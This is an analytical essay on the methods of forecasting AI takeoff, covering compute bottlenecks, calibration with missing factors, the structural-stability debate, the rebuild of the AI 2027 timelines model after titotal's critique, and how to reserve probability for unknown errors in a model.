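A local elasticity is a parameter that stands in for an unknown function. It can show whether progress is self-sustaining now, but forecasting takeoff also requires knowing how the elasticity will change. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which it falls to zero. Suppose training an AI takes two processes whose compute requirements add up, and AI can improve only one of them. As that process comes to need less compute, the other makes up nearly all of the total, and further improvement barely reduces it. They call the result a growth spurt. The arithmetic is the same as in the CES example, with the second process in place of the experiments.

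To measure how far labour can replace compute, they suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. This would be expensive, so they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. In the worked example, doubling the researchers multiplies progress by 1.33 under both functions, and doubling both inputs multiplies it by 2. But doubling only the compute multiplies progress by 1.33 under the CES function and by 1.5 under the Cobb-Douglas function. A survey could therefore distinguish the two functions where records of growing labour did not, if managers can reliably tell a gain of 33% from one of 50%.

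Another option is to leave the compute bottleneck out and limit the conclusion accordingly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI labour can replace human labour in research, and sets aside whether a shortage of compute could stop an explosion. Its model also has an elasticity of substitution between 0 and 1, but it measures how well one research task can substitute for another, so it doesn't account for scarce compute. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its AI 2027 timelines model, it took the more laborious approach of adding experiment compute to the equations.

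### What a missing factor does to the other parameters

In the worked example, the fitted exponent of 0.415 predicts small changes well, but its value partly reflects the missing experiments. A reader could easily mistake it for a fact about research alone. Statisticians who calibrate computer models of physical systems have studied this problem in detail.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) used a simple machine to illustrate a parameter standing in for a missing factor, and *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) uses the same example. The machine turns effort x into work. Without losses it would deliver 0.65x, but its losses grow with effort, so it delivers 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). A modeller who doesn't know about the losses models the work as θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency, and estimates θ from 31 measurements at efforts of up to 4.

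If the loads are evenly spaced from 0.2 to 4, the best-fitting θ is about 0.565. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard error of θ is less than 0.001, so the true efficiency of 0.65 is more than a hundred standard errors away. More measurements in the same range would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate, so the modeller would become more certain of a wrong number.

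The same thing happens in less artificial cases. In *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022), a simplified model of blood flow gave biased and overconfident estimates of its two physical parameters when the calibration ignored the model's error. A toy example in *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) gave the same result.

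Kennedy and O'Hagan had proposed a remedy in 2001, which was to add the model's own error to the equation:

measurement = model prediction + δ(x) + measurement error

The discrepancy term δ(x) is an unknown function of the conditions x. Modellers often give it a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over curves, and estimate it together with the model's parameters. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) explains that this helps keep errors in the model's structure from distorting the parameters. It recommends adding the term when the gaps between measurements and predictions form a smooth or correlated pattern. The machine's gaps form such a pattern, because the fitted line runs below the true output up to a load of about 3 and above it after that.

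But the measurements constrain only the sum of the prediction and the discrepancy δ. An efficiency of 0.65 with a negative δ fits them as well as an efficiency of 0.5 with a positive δ. The modeller needs outside knowledge to recover the true efficiency, such as knowing that losses vanish at very small loads, which means δ starts at zero with zero slope. *Physical Parameter Calibration* reports that Kennedy and O'Hagan's method does well on the machine with an informative prior. However, such a prior places strong quantitative conditions on the slope and curvature of δ, and modellers rarely know enough to set them.

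Predicting outside the measured range is harder still. At a load of 100, the machine delivers 10.8. The fitted efficiency of 0.565 predicts 56.5. The correct efficiency of 0.65 does even worse, predicting 65, because the fitted value partly accounts for the losses. Using the correct efficiency also requires extending δ to a load of 100, but far from any data, a standard Gaussian process's best guess for δ returns to its prior average, usually zero.

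Takeoff forecasters are in the same position, because no company has yet had a thousand times today's research labour. A discrepancy term fitted to past progress would usefully widen the uncertainty about the parameters. But it would reveal a ceiling only if the forecaster specified how the omitted factor behaves as labour grows, which is already most of the work of building new structure. Lifland's allowance for unknown mistakes resembles a discrepancy term applied to a single output, the date of AC, without specifying the conditions under which the error grows or shrinks.

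### Can small structural errors ruin a forecast?

So far the missing factors have caused large errors only when someone extrapolated a long way. But Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that even a very slight structural error can ruin the probability forecasts of a nonlinear model, which is one whose outputs are not proportional to its inputs. They point out that no parameter values will make a model perfect if its equations have the wrong form.

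Their example is a pond of fast-breeding fish, where r is the density of fish as a fraction of the maximum. An apprentice forecaster uses the equation

next week's r = 4r(1 − r),

while the true law is

next week's r = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³).

The two equations' predictions for the following week never differ by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting values close to the true one and ran them through both equations. The two distributions overlapped fairly well after two weeks and after four. By the eighth week they barely overlapped, so the apprentice was giving high probabilities to events that did not happen. Frigg and colleagues repeated the test with 2,048 different starting distributions. At eight weeks, the apprentice's probabilities were close to the true ones in only about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as far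 off as in the first trial.

The forecast fails quickly because, under the apprentice's equation, small errors roughly double each week on average. Eight doublings turn an error of 0.005 into 1.28, which is more than the range of possible densities. Errors also double for a forecaster who has the correct equation but imprecise measurements of the pond, but that forecaster can start from a spread of values and still get informative probabilities. The apprentice also starts from a spread, but the wrong equation shifts it to the wrong densities.

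Frigg and colleagues also had the apprentice run a casino that offered odds based on his four-week forecasts, which had looked good. The gamblers had no better information than he did and bet by simple rules. In 2,048 trials with a starting capital of £1 million, most of the casinos went bankrupt after a few rounds, and none survived more than 40 rounds. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should have to show that it is structurally stable, meaning that small changes to its equations only slightly change its behaviour. They admit they have no rigorous proof that the problem is general.

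The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in two papers. *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* (Winsberg and Goodwin 2016) identifies some climate modelling projects as the presumptive targets. *Missing the Forest for the Fish* treats the case against such models as an argument by analogy. The pond example shows that one model can fail in this way, but the conclusion extends to other models only as far as they resemble the pond model in the relevant respects. Goodwin and Winsberg argue that many predictive models differ from it in ways that matter.

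Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) point out in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* that a lack of structural stability is a much weaker property than it sounds. A model lacks structural stability if, within any distance of it, however small, at least one other model behaves differently in kind. All the other nearby models could give almost identical forecasts. The definition also doesn't measure how large the resulting errors are. Models of the solar system, for example, are structurally unstable but predict very well.

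Nabergall and colleagues also object to calling the two fish equations close. Frigg and colleagues measured closeness by the largest error after one step. But they prove that any bounded function, if scaled down enough, can be added to an equation while keeping this error as small as one likes. The equations near the apprentice's therefore include some that behave in almost any way. It is no surprise that one of them diverges quickly, and this is not evidence that modellers actually make mistakes of that kind.

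Nabergall and colleagues accept that structural errors are sometimes disastrous. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy, one major weather model correctly predicted landfall in New York, while another predicted that the storm would head out to sea. Atmospheric models that omitted chemical reactions on polar clouds could not have produced the ozone hole from any starting conditions. The ozone hole is the closer parallel to an outside-context problem, because the error was a missing process. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that one has to examine the evidence for each model separately.

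Frigg and Smith replied in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022) that these criticisms fail. They restate their claim as one about structurally unstable models, in which any structural error limits the quality of probability forecasts in principle. This is narrower than their 2014 claim, which covered any nonlinear model with the slightest error. Nabergall and colleagues are more convincing about where the burden of proof should lie, because a single constructed example and an admittedly unproven generalisation are not enough reason to suspect every nonlinear model. Their advice to judge case by case still requires checking whether structural error undermines the forecasts of takeoff models.

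Feedback in a takeoff model can magnify small errors, though it does not scramble the starting values as the fish equation does. In the AI Futures Model, with chips and coding held fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency S varies as S^p, where p is the difference between m and β. Suppose S starts at 1 and time is measured in units that make the initial growth rate 1. With p = 0.1, S after time t is (1 − 0.1t)^−10, and with p = −0.1 it is (1 + 0.1t)^10. After one unit of time the values are 2.87 and 2.59, a difference of about 10% that noisy measurements could easily hide. After five units they are 1,024 and 58. After ten units the first is infinite and the second is 1,024.

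An omitted factor that lowered p from 0.1 to −0.1 would therefore barely show in early data, yet it would determine whether an explosion occurred. If its effect on p is constant, a forecaster can widen the prior on p to include both values, and the model's runs will cover both outcomes. But a compute bottleneck typically tightens as AI labour grows, so p would fall during the run and the forecaster would need an equation for how it falls.

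## What changed when the AI 2027 timelines model was rebuilt?

When the AI Futures Project replaced its April 2025 timelines model in December 2025, its forecast date for the superhuman coder moved about five years later. The group estimated how much each change to the model contributed to this shift. This makes the rebuild the best documented case for comparing parameter changes with structural changes, although the two are hard to distinguish.

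### The April 2025 model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presented two models of when a leading company would develop a superhuman coder. Both assumed no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply disruption. The simpler one extended METR's trend in time horizons, starting from 15 minutes, the length of task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 80% of the time. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic guessed a month and a half.

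The first doubling of the horizon took 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every later doubling takes the same time, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. He gave the remaining 10% to subexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% more time than the one before.

With 2,000 working hours in a year, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16.3 doublings. The model added four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough. It then allowed for AI speeding up AI research. It measured progress in months at the pace of 2024, and a multiplier raised the pace of algorithmic progress from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 at the superhuman coder. Progress from extra computing power, the other half of the total, kept its old pace. Lifland's median values give roughly these results:

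| Growth of the time horizon | Progress needed, in months at 2024's pace | Calendar months, with AI speeding up research |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 41 | 21 |
| Exponential | 77 | 40 |
| Subexponential | 172 | 90 |

Counting from April 2025, the first two rows give January 2027 and August 2028. These are close to the group's own results for the same settings, January 2027 and September 2028. The research speed-up nearly halved the wait in every row, so it mattered about as much as the choice between exponential and superexponential growth. When the group ran the model many times with varying parameters, Lifland's median was August 2027.

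The second model began with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks built by METR. It estimated when AI would match the best humans on those tasks, then added time for the remaining gaps between such an AI and a superhuman coder, such as handling large codebases or working without feedback. Lifland included a median of 5.5 months for gaps he could not name. His median date for a superhuman coder under this model was December 2028.

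### Objections to the curve and the code

The most detailed criticism was titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025. One of its targets was the superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, or 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond. For later dates the formula returns complex numbers. A Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds and found that the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026. As titotal granted, an odd formula can be a good approximation over a short period, but anyone proposing one needs strong evidence for it. The April version gave no range of uncertainty for the 10% figure, although few numbers in the model mattered more.

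The evidence for acceleration was thin. Lifland and Jurkovic had cited the fact that companies now release their systems sooner after training them, but titotal showed that this is evidence against acceleration. If companies took longer to release older systems, they had built them earlier than the trend assumes, so the recent rise was less steep than it looked. Lifland agreed to drop the argument. METR had also found that horizons were doubling every 3.5 months, compared with every seven months over the longer run, but a change to a faster exponential trend or a temporary boost would explain that as well as acceleration would.

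The remaining arguments were conceptual. Someone who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-month one, so long horizons might double more easily than short ones. titotal doubted that this holds for AI, which learns from examples, because there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects than of week-long ones. Lifland and Jurkovic also suggested that a superhuman AI would have an infinite horizon, but they hedged this so heavily that it added little support.

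METR's data could not settle the matter. titotal fitted the superexponential formula to the 11 data points, then fitted another accelerating curve that also had three adjustable numbers. The two fits were almost indistinguishable. Yet one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with some argument for trusting it or for ignoring part of the data, gave the following dates:

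| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Reaches Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid 2026 | mid 2026 |
| Superexponential, with Jurkovic's parameters and the research speed-up | mid 2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the recent fast pace | mid 2027 | mid 2029 |
| Slowly accelerating, fitted to all the data | mid 2029 | mid 2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
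| Levelling off at ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of these. The table shows that the choice of equation alone could move the date by almost a decade, or remove it altogether, while the April model's parameter ranges explored only a few of the possible equations.

The code and the write-up also differed. For the second model, Lifland and Jurkovic described fitting an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would match the best humans in 2026. The simulation used a range of dates entered by each forecaster instead of the fitted date, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first called the write-up's description false, then withdrew the charge because one of its tables did list the ranges. The group reasonably considers such adjustments legitimate, but a reader could easily have thought that the benchmark data influenced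 the forecast more than they did.

A graph on the *AI 2027* website showed horizons rising steeply, and members of the group publicly compared new AI systems with it, but the curve did not come from the model. The group apologised and later found a coding error in the graph. It also argued that the graph had understated the group's case, because the curve gave longer horizons for 2025 than a typical run of the model and so made the new systems look less impressive.

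### What the group defended and what it corrected

In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group defended superexponential growth and said it should have assigned it a probability above 45%. Part of the disagreement was over what an infinite horizon means. titotal took it to mean that an AI could do a task that would take a person forever, while the group means that the AI succeeds at least 80% of the time on human tasks of any length. An AI much better than every human coder would probably meet that standard, since longer tasks also come with more time and computing power. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, because an exponential curve can't reach infinity at a finite amount of compute.

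This is a good argument that growth will eventually accelerate, but it doesn't establish when. The horizon could grow exponentially until just before the end. The group thinks such an abrupt change is unlikely and expects the acceleration to show earlier, but that is a judgement about AI and doesn't follow from the definition. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) takes the view that horizons at 50% success are already well into superexponential growth. That supports the group's view, though the post is mainly about software tasks whose results are easy to check, and the April model used horizons at 80% success.

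The group also had an answer to the nanosecond test. If acceleration depends on how capable the AI is, a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling, which moves the whole curve later. A trend with a doubling time of 4.5 months at 15 minutes would have had a doubling time of about 16 years at 15 nanoseconds, and would have taken about 160 years to grow from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes. This resolves the problem with the curve, but it also means the starting horizon and the first doubling time are not separate parameters, even though the code let a user change either one alone.

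Lifland checked the constant 10% against his own sense of coding work. When he compared the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks, his answers implied that each doubling should need about 7% less progress than the one before. From weeks to years, they implied 30%. No constant rate matches both figures, but he tried other formulas and found none that fit better and was similarly simple. The December model therefore kept a constant rate, with a median of 8%. At that rate, reaching an infinite horizon takes 12.5 times as much progress as the first doubling, instead of ten times as much. Lifland adjusted a parameter in response to a possible structural fault because his intuitions were too weak to justify a more complicated equation.

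The research speed-up contained an outright bug. titotal ran its formula backwards and found that it made AI progress in early 2025 about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The code raised the multiplier from 1.1 to 8.5 in equal percentage steps, so that halfway it stood at

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06.

Lifland had meant to apply the steps to the gain above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway, the multiplier should have been

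1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87.

With the intended formula, the exponential run takes about 50 months instead of 40, and the superexponential run takes 27 instead of 21. The group estimated that this shifted its median by nine months. The repaired model's superexponential curve also fitted METR's past data much better, but the group admitted that this was partly luck, since it had not run the model backwards before publishing.

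Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few of the group's own, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, almost doubling the wait from April 2025. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group called such revisions normal in a young field and pointed to Davidson's takeoff model, whose date moved from about 2040 to about 2030 once someone corrected its key parameters. That is a fair defence of publishing early, but it is also a reason for readers to treat the first dates from any such model as very provisional.

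### Is a flawed model better than intuition?

titotal thought that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little behind it, and declined to offer another. Any alternative would also be shaky, and precise dates would make people overconfident. Better to choose plans that survive extreme uncertainty. The critique also listed factors the model omitted, among them data, regulation, investment and the supply of talent, and argued that adding still more parameters to 11 data points would only make matters worse.

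Lifland replied in the *Response to titotal's critique* that decisions imply a forecast whether or not anyone writes it down. A student who chooses law school without thinking about AI has in effect assumed that AI won't disrupt legal careers soon. Extreme uncertainty also implies a forecast. Spreading the arrival of human-level AI evenly over the next thousand years gives the coming decade a 1% chance, which supports very different plans from giving some weight to the short timelines of people at AI companies. On complexity, forecasters who leave an important factor out of a model usually adjust for it by intuition anyway, and Lifland would rather have the adjustment where others can see it.

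The history of the forecasts gives him some support. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland moved his median for human-level AI from 2035 to 2032 in late 2024, partly because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected. Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of the argument behind the RE-Bench model. Lifland recalled on AXRP that Kokotajlo's earlier date had rested on a feeling that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks and mainly needed training on those. So the models changed their makers' forecasts, and helped narrow the gap between the two men from about eight years to four.

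Strangers can also check an explicit model. titotal exposed the bug by running a formula backwards, which nobody could have done with a hunch. But the episode is much weaker evidence that the model gave better dates than intuition did. Lifland's own forecast of 2030, which he had moved later using his judgement, was closer to the corrected median than the model's original output was. Judged by the group's later model, modelling and intuition together did better than the model alone. This comparison does not test the group's claim, which was that the two together do better than intuition alone.

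### Where the five years came from

The five-year figure compares two single runs, each with superexponential growth and every parameter at Lifland's median value. The old run reached the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. The delay is three and a quarter years if the new run is instead compared with the old exponential run, which reached that milestone in September 2028.

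A run at median parameters need not give the same date as the median of many runs with varying parameters, or the year the forecasters consider most likely. The AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian* and other newspapers had compared its old most likely year with the new model's output at median parameters, which exaggerated the change. But the medians of the two models also differ by about five years, and repairing the old model had already moved its median to November 2029, which accounts for nearly half of that difference.

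The group's approximate breakdown was as follows:

| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year | Parameter |
| Smaller effect of automation before the superhuman coder | 2 years | Structure, a bug and a new way to interpolate |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year | Input |
| Compute for experiments added to the equations | 1 year | Structure |

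The first row is the clearest case. About 0.6 years of the change came from new data and required no change to the equations. The data showed that the horizon at 80% success had grown more slowly than the old median parameters predicted.

The second row contains the diminishing returns that the old model ignored. In that model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency grew twice as fast forever. The new model represents diminishing returns with β in its equation for software efficiency, dS/dt = R × S^(1−β). Suppose research effort has been doubling every year, and software has been improving at the steady rate this allows. AI then doubles effort overnight. Software at first improves at twice its old rate, but research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the rate falls to 1.33 times the old one after one year and 1.14 times after two. The company stays ahead of where it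 would have been, but the growth rate gradually returns to normal unless AI keeps adding to research effort.

The new equation looks like a change of structure, but setting β to zero and holding human effort constant gives the old behaviour. A modeller who already had that equation could therefore describe the whole correction as a change in β. Nobody could have corrected the model by changing β in April 2025, because the model didn't contain it. For someone deciding whether to repair a model or rebuild it, that limit matters more than how the change can be described afterwards.

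The rest of the second row concerns how much AI helps before it can do all the coding. The old model used a curve between the speed-up today and the speed-up at the superhuman coder. The new one estimates the share of coding tasks that AI can do and treats the remaining tasks as a bottleneck. With its default settings, and assuming AI does its share instantly, coding goes about 1.7 times as fast when half the tasks are automated, 5.6 times at 90% and 32 times at 99%. Most of the benefit comes as automation approaches 100%, and the limited supply of chips for experiments reduces it further. About half of the difference between the old and new speed-ups came from the bug. The other half came from the old model's more optimistic curve. It is arguable whether this half is a parameter change or a structural one, because a modeller could have lowered the curve without describing any tasks.

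The forecasts of compute and staff in the third row are inputs, since the model does not calculate them. In practice they resemble parameters, because someone chooses the growth rates and can change them without changing an equation. But the simple April formula could not include a slowing chip supply in the research speed-up, so part of the year in that row depended on having a model that could use the new forecast.

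The fourth row seems to be a structural change, because the old equations counted only labour as an input to software research. Lifland and Jurkovic had already allowed for scarce compute when they chose their parameter values. They suggested, for example, that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15% because of compute bottlenecks. But that allowance could not change with the balance between labour and chips, so the rebuilt model gives compute its own term.

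New structure accounts for at least one year, from experiment compute, and at most about three years, if diminishing returns explain the whole second row. The bug accounts for a year at most. The group did not divide the second row, and even its rounded figures depend on the order in which it made the changes. Suppose a project needs 60 months of work and proceeds at double speed, so that it takes 30 months. Raising the work to 90 months adds 15 months, and then removing the speed-up adds another 45. In the opposite order, each change adds 30 months, for the same total of 60.

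The old model could have produced the new date without any of this structure. In its exponential version, with the bug left in, a doubling time of about nine months would also have put the superhuman coder near the end of 2031, and nine months was the top of Lifland and Jurkovic's original 80% range. The new equations matter for questions the old model couldn't handle, such as how slower growth in the chip supply would affect software research.

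### The new takeoff framework

The December model also replaced the separate takeoff model published with *AI 2027*. Some of the old model's estimates of how long human researchers would need relied on a number, r. When r is above 1, each doubling of research speed comes sooner than the last, even without more chips. The group had inferred r from its guess about a single step, from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher.

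The new model builds the corresponding number from separate estimates of β and of m, the exponent for research taste. With chips and coding held fixed, research speed grows as S^m, so it doubles when S has grown by a factor of 2^(1/m). Since the time S takes to double varies as S^(β−m), each doubling of research speed takes

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. The old model's formula was b = 2^(1/r − 1), so r corresponds to m/β. This part of the takeoff calculation kept its mathematical form, and what changed was how the group estimated the number that goes into it.

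The rebuilt model was much less aggressive. The old values of r ran from 1.56 to 2.77, which made each doubling take between 64% and 78% as long as the last. The new median values are m = 0.248 and β = 0.315, which give a b of about 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. Most of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste. The group had little direct evidence about taste, so it based this estimate on how fast AI has passed through the range of human performance on various other measures.

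Doublings still accelerate in 38% of the runs because the median is close to the dividing line. Raising m by about 27% would be enough to bring b below 1, and an estimate borrowed from other skills could easily be wrong by that much. m has to be about twice β to match the old model's typical acceleration, which happens less often.

The new model also includes growth in the company's computing power, which the old takeoff model left out. Even if better research taste cannot sustain a takeoff alone, the arrival of more chips may still lead to superintelligence in a few years. This structural change lowers the probabilities of both very fast and very slow takeoffs. The median takeoff became slower, but the new model still assigns a 38% probability to takeoffs at least as fast as the old median.

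That percentage reflects uncertainty about m and β but is conditional on the equations being right. The model assumes, for example, that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Before the model's limits on taste take effect, the same rule implies that an AI three times as far above the median gets about 50 times as much. No human data extend that far, and a wider range for the 3.7 would not show whether gains keep multiplying this way.

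In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more, at that stage, than evidence about particular parameter values. He trusted the model less for takeoff than for the arrival of automated coding, and he expected little new evidence on takeoff during the following year. He still wanted better parameter estimates, but they could not resolve some of his doubts, including one about work that has to happen in sequence. The model treats compute for experiments as the main limit on research, but some experiments may take weeks however many chips a company has. If so, a better estimate of m would make the forecast more precise but not more realistic.

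## Can a reserved probability cover factors nobody has thought of?

A wider prior on a parameter covers only the futures that a model's equations can produce. A forecaster can also reserve some probability for the possibility that the equations are wrong, without knowing what the mistake is. But the forecaster still has to guess how likely a fast takeoff is if the equations are wrong, and how much to raise the reserved probability when something happens that was unlikely under the model, because neither number can be calculated from the model.

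### Splitting the forecast in two

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the arithmetic for very unlikely catastrophes, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. They point out that a safety report gives only the probability of disaster assuming that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

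P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Now let X be a fast takeoff. Suppose the model gives it a 30% chance, the forecaster is 80% confident in the model, and the forecaster's guess is 15% if the model is wrong. Then

P(X) = 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 15% = 24% + 3% = 27%

The reserve lowers the forecast by three points. It would have changed nothing if the guess had also been 30%. With 80% confidence in the model, the forecast must lie between 24% (if the guess is 0%) and 44% (if the guess is 100%).

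A reserve matters much more when the model assigns an event a probability near zero. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues expected the correction to be trivial for events that are already fairly likely, but they had in mind arguments that rarely fail, and takeoff models are much less reliable. With Kokotajlo's parameters, the AI Futures Project's August 2026 model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's study in November. If Kokotajlo had kept a 20% reserve and given the speed-up a 25% chance within it, his total would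 have been about 8%, most of it from the reserve.

Ord and colleagues call an argument sound if its theory and model are adequate and its calculations are correct. A theory or model is adequate if it is accurate enough for the question at hand, so a takeoff model can be wrong in many details and still be adequate for deciding whether takeoff is fast. They find the usual distinction between model uncertainty and parameter uncertainty too crude, because it leaves out calculation errors and failures of the background theory. The bug in the April 2025 timelines model was a calculation error, while its neglect of diminishing returns was a fault in the model.

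Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is an example of a failure of theory. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay generates heat inside the planet. Checking his equations more carefully would not have revealed this missing source.

The 80% could be the product of a 95% chance that the theory is adequate, an 88% chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and a 96% chance that the calculations are right. Independent checking can quickly raise confidence in the calculations, and more slowly in the model. It does little to raise confidence in the theory, which is what an unknown factor like radioactivity would make inadequate. Most of this 20% reserve therefore covers ordinary mistakes in the model and calculations rather than things nobody has thought of.

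Forecasters have reserved probability this way before. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on biological anchors estimated when transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, would become affordable to train. It compared the computation required with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up. The weights on its six hypotheses added up to 90%, leaving 10% for possibilities outside all of them. David Roodman's review, quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, objected to mixing frameworks that contradict one another, which is a separate issue from reserving probability outside them all.

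Such a remainder still needs a distribution over dates. If it adds nothing to the chance of transformative AI by 2040 or any other date, it has the same effect as assigning a 10% probability to later dates. It also can't correct errors in the stated hypotheses. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a critical look back at the report, Kokotajlo's main improvement was to discard the biological anchors and use his own estimates of the computation needed. He had to supply those estimates himself, because a remainder only represents the chance that the answer lies outside the stated hypotheses.

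### Why no rule can update the reserve

In 1970, the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed reserving probability for a catch-all hypothesis, which covers everything outside the stated hypotheses. When only one model is under consideration, the catch-all is the claim that the model is wrong.

Forecasters normally update hypotheses by Bayes' rule. They multiply each hypothesis's probability by its likelihood, which is the probability it gave to the evidence that turned up, and then rescale the results to add up to 100%. Suppose that something happens to which the model gave a 5% chance. If the catch-all started at 20%, its new probability is

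0.2 × L / (0.2 × L + 0.8 × 5%)

where L is the probability of the same evidence under the catch-all. The answer depends almost entirely on L:

| Probability of the evidence if the model is wrong | Catch-all after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 100% | 83% |

Nobody knows which row is right, because "the model is wrong" doesn't describe a mechanism, so no predictions follow from it. An event that is improbable under the model is evidence against it only to the extent that the event would have been more probable under an alternative. The catch-all's probability can't rise above 83% here, because no likelihood exceeds 100%, but that leaves a very wide range.

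Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, calls the likelihood on the catch-all "utterly intractable", because calculating it would require predicting the future course of science. The statistician George Barnard had raised the underlying difficulty in a discussion with Leonard Savage published in 1962 and reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2014). He pointed out that probabilities must add up to one over all possible hypotheses, but nobody can list them all.

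Salmon avoids this problem by comparing only the stated theories. When one theory's updated probability is divided by another's, the catch-all term appears in both denominators and cancels. For example, Galileo's observation of the full set of phases of Venus was certain under Copernicus's system and impossible under Ptolemy's, so it decides between them without a catch-all. But the observation was also certain under Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. Anyone who had listed only Copernicus's and Ptolemy's systems would have correctly chosen Copernicus's but become far too confident in it.

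Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) give a smaller example of the same problem in *New Theory about Old Evidence*. A food inspector tests five dishes at a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and about three in ten thousand if it is careless. If she considered the two equally likely before the tests, carelessness is now more than three million times as likely as care. She then realizes that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case five positives were certain. If contamination and carelessness have equal priors, contamination is now 3,125 times as likely as carelessness.

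Both of the inspector's original hypotheses made the result very unlikely, which was a good reason to look for another one. But she could not have calculated how likely it was that another one existed. Wenmackers and Romeijn assign no definite value to either the prior or the likelihood of the catch-all. They accept that all the inspector's numbers are then conditional on the truth being among the hypotheses she has stated. That is honest, but a takeoff forecaster who does the same has to publish the model's 30% with that condition attached, and can no longer calculate the 27%.

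Putting a number on the reserve creates another problem, because the prior for each new hypothesis has to come out of it. The philosopher John Earman called this step shaving off, and he worried that later theories would get smaller and smaller shares. If each new hypothesis takes half of what remains of a 20% reserve, the first gets 10% and the fourth only 1.25%. If the evidence is twenty times as likely under a new hypothesis as under its rivals, a hypothesis that starts at 10% rises to 69%, but one that starts at 1.25% reaches only 20%.

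Shimony wanted to prevent this kind of unfairness. *Vindication*, his reply to a critic, restates his requirement that every seriously proposed hypothesis start with a prior high enough to give it a chance of winning. A forecaster can meet this requirement by moving probability from the stated hypotheses to the reserve, but that is a new judgement rather than an update on evidence.

The forecaster also has to update the forecast for the case where the model is wrong, as well as the size of the reserve. Suppose the catch-all rises to 71%, as in the row of the table above, and the model still gives a fast takeoff 30%. If the forecaster keeps the guess of 15% for the case where the model is wrong, the total probability of a fast takeoff falls from 27% to 19%. That would be perverse if the surprise was that AI had progressed much faster than expected. In that case the forecaster has to raise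 the 15% too, and raising it to 50%, for example, would make the total 44%. Bayes' rule can't supply the new figure, because the catch-all makes no definite predictions.

### What happens when someone thinks of the missing factor

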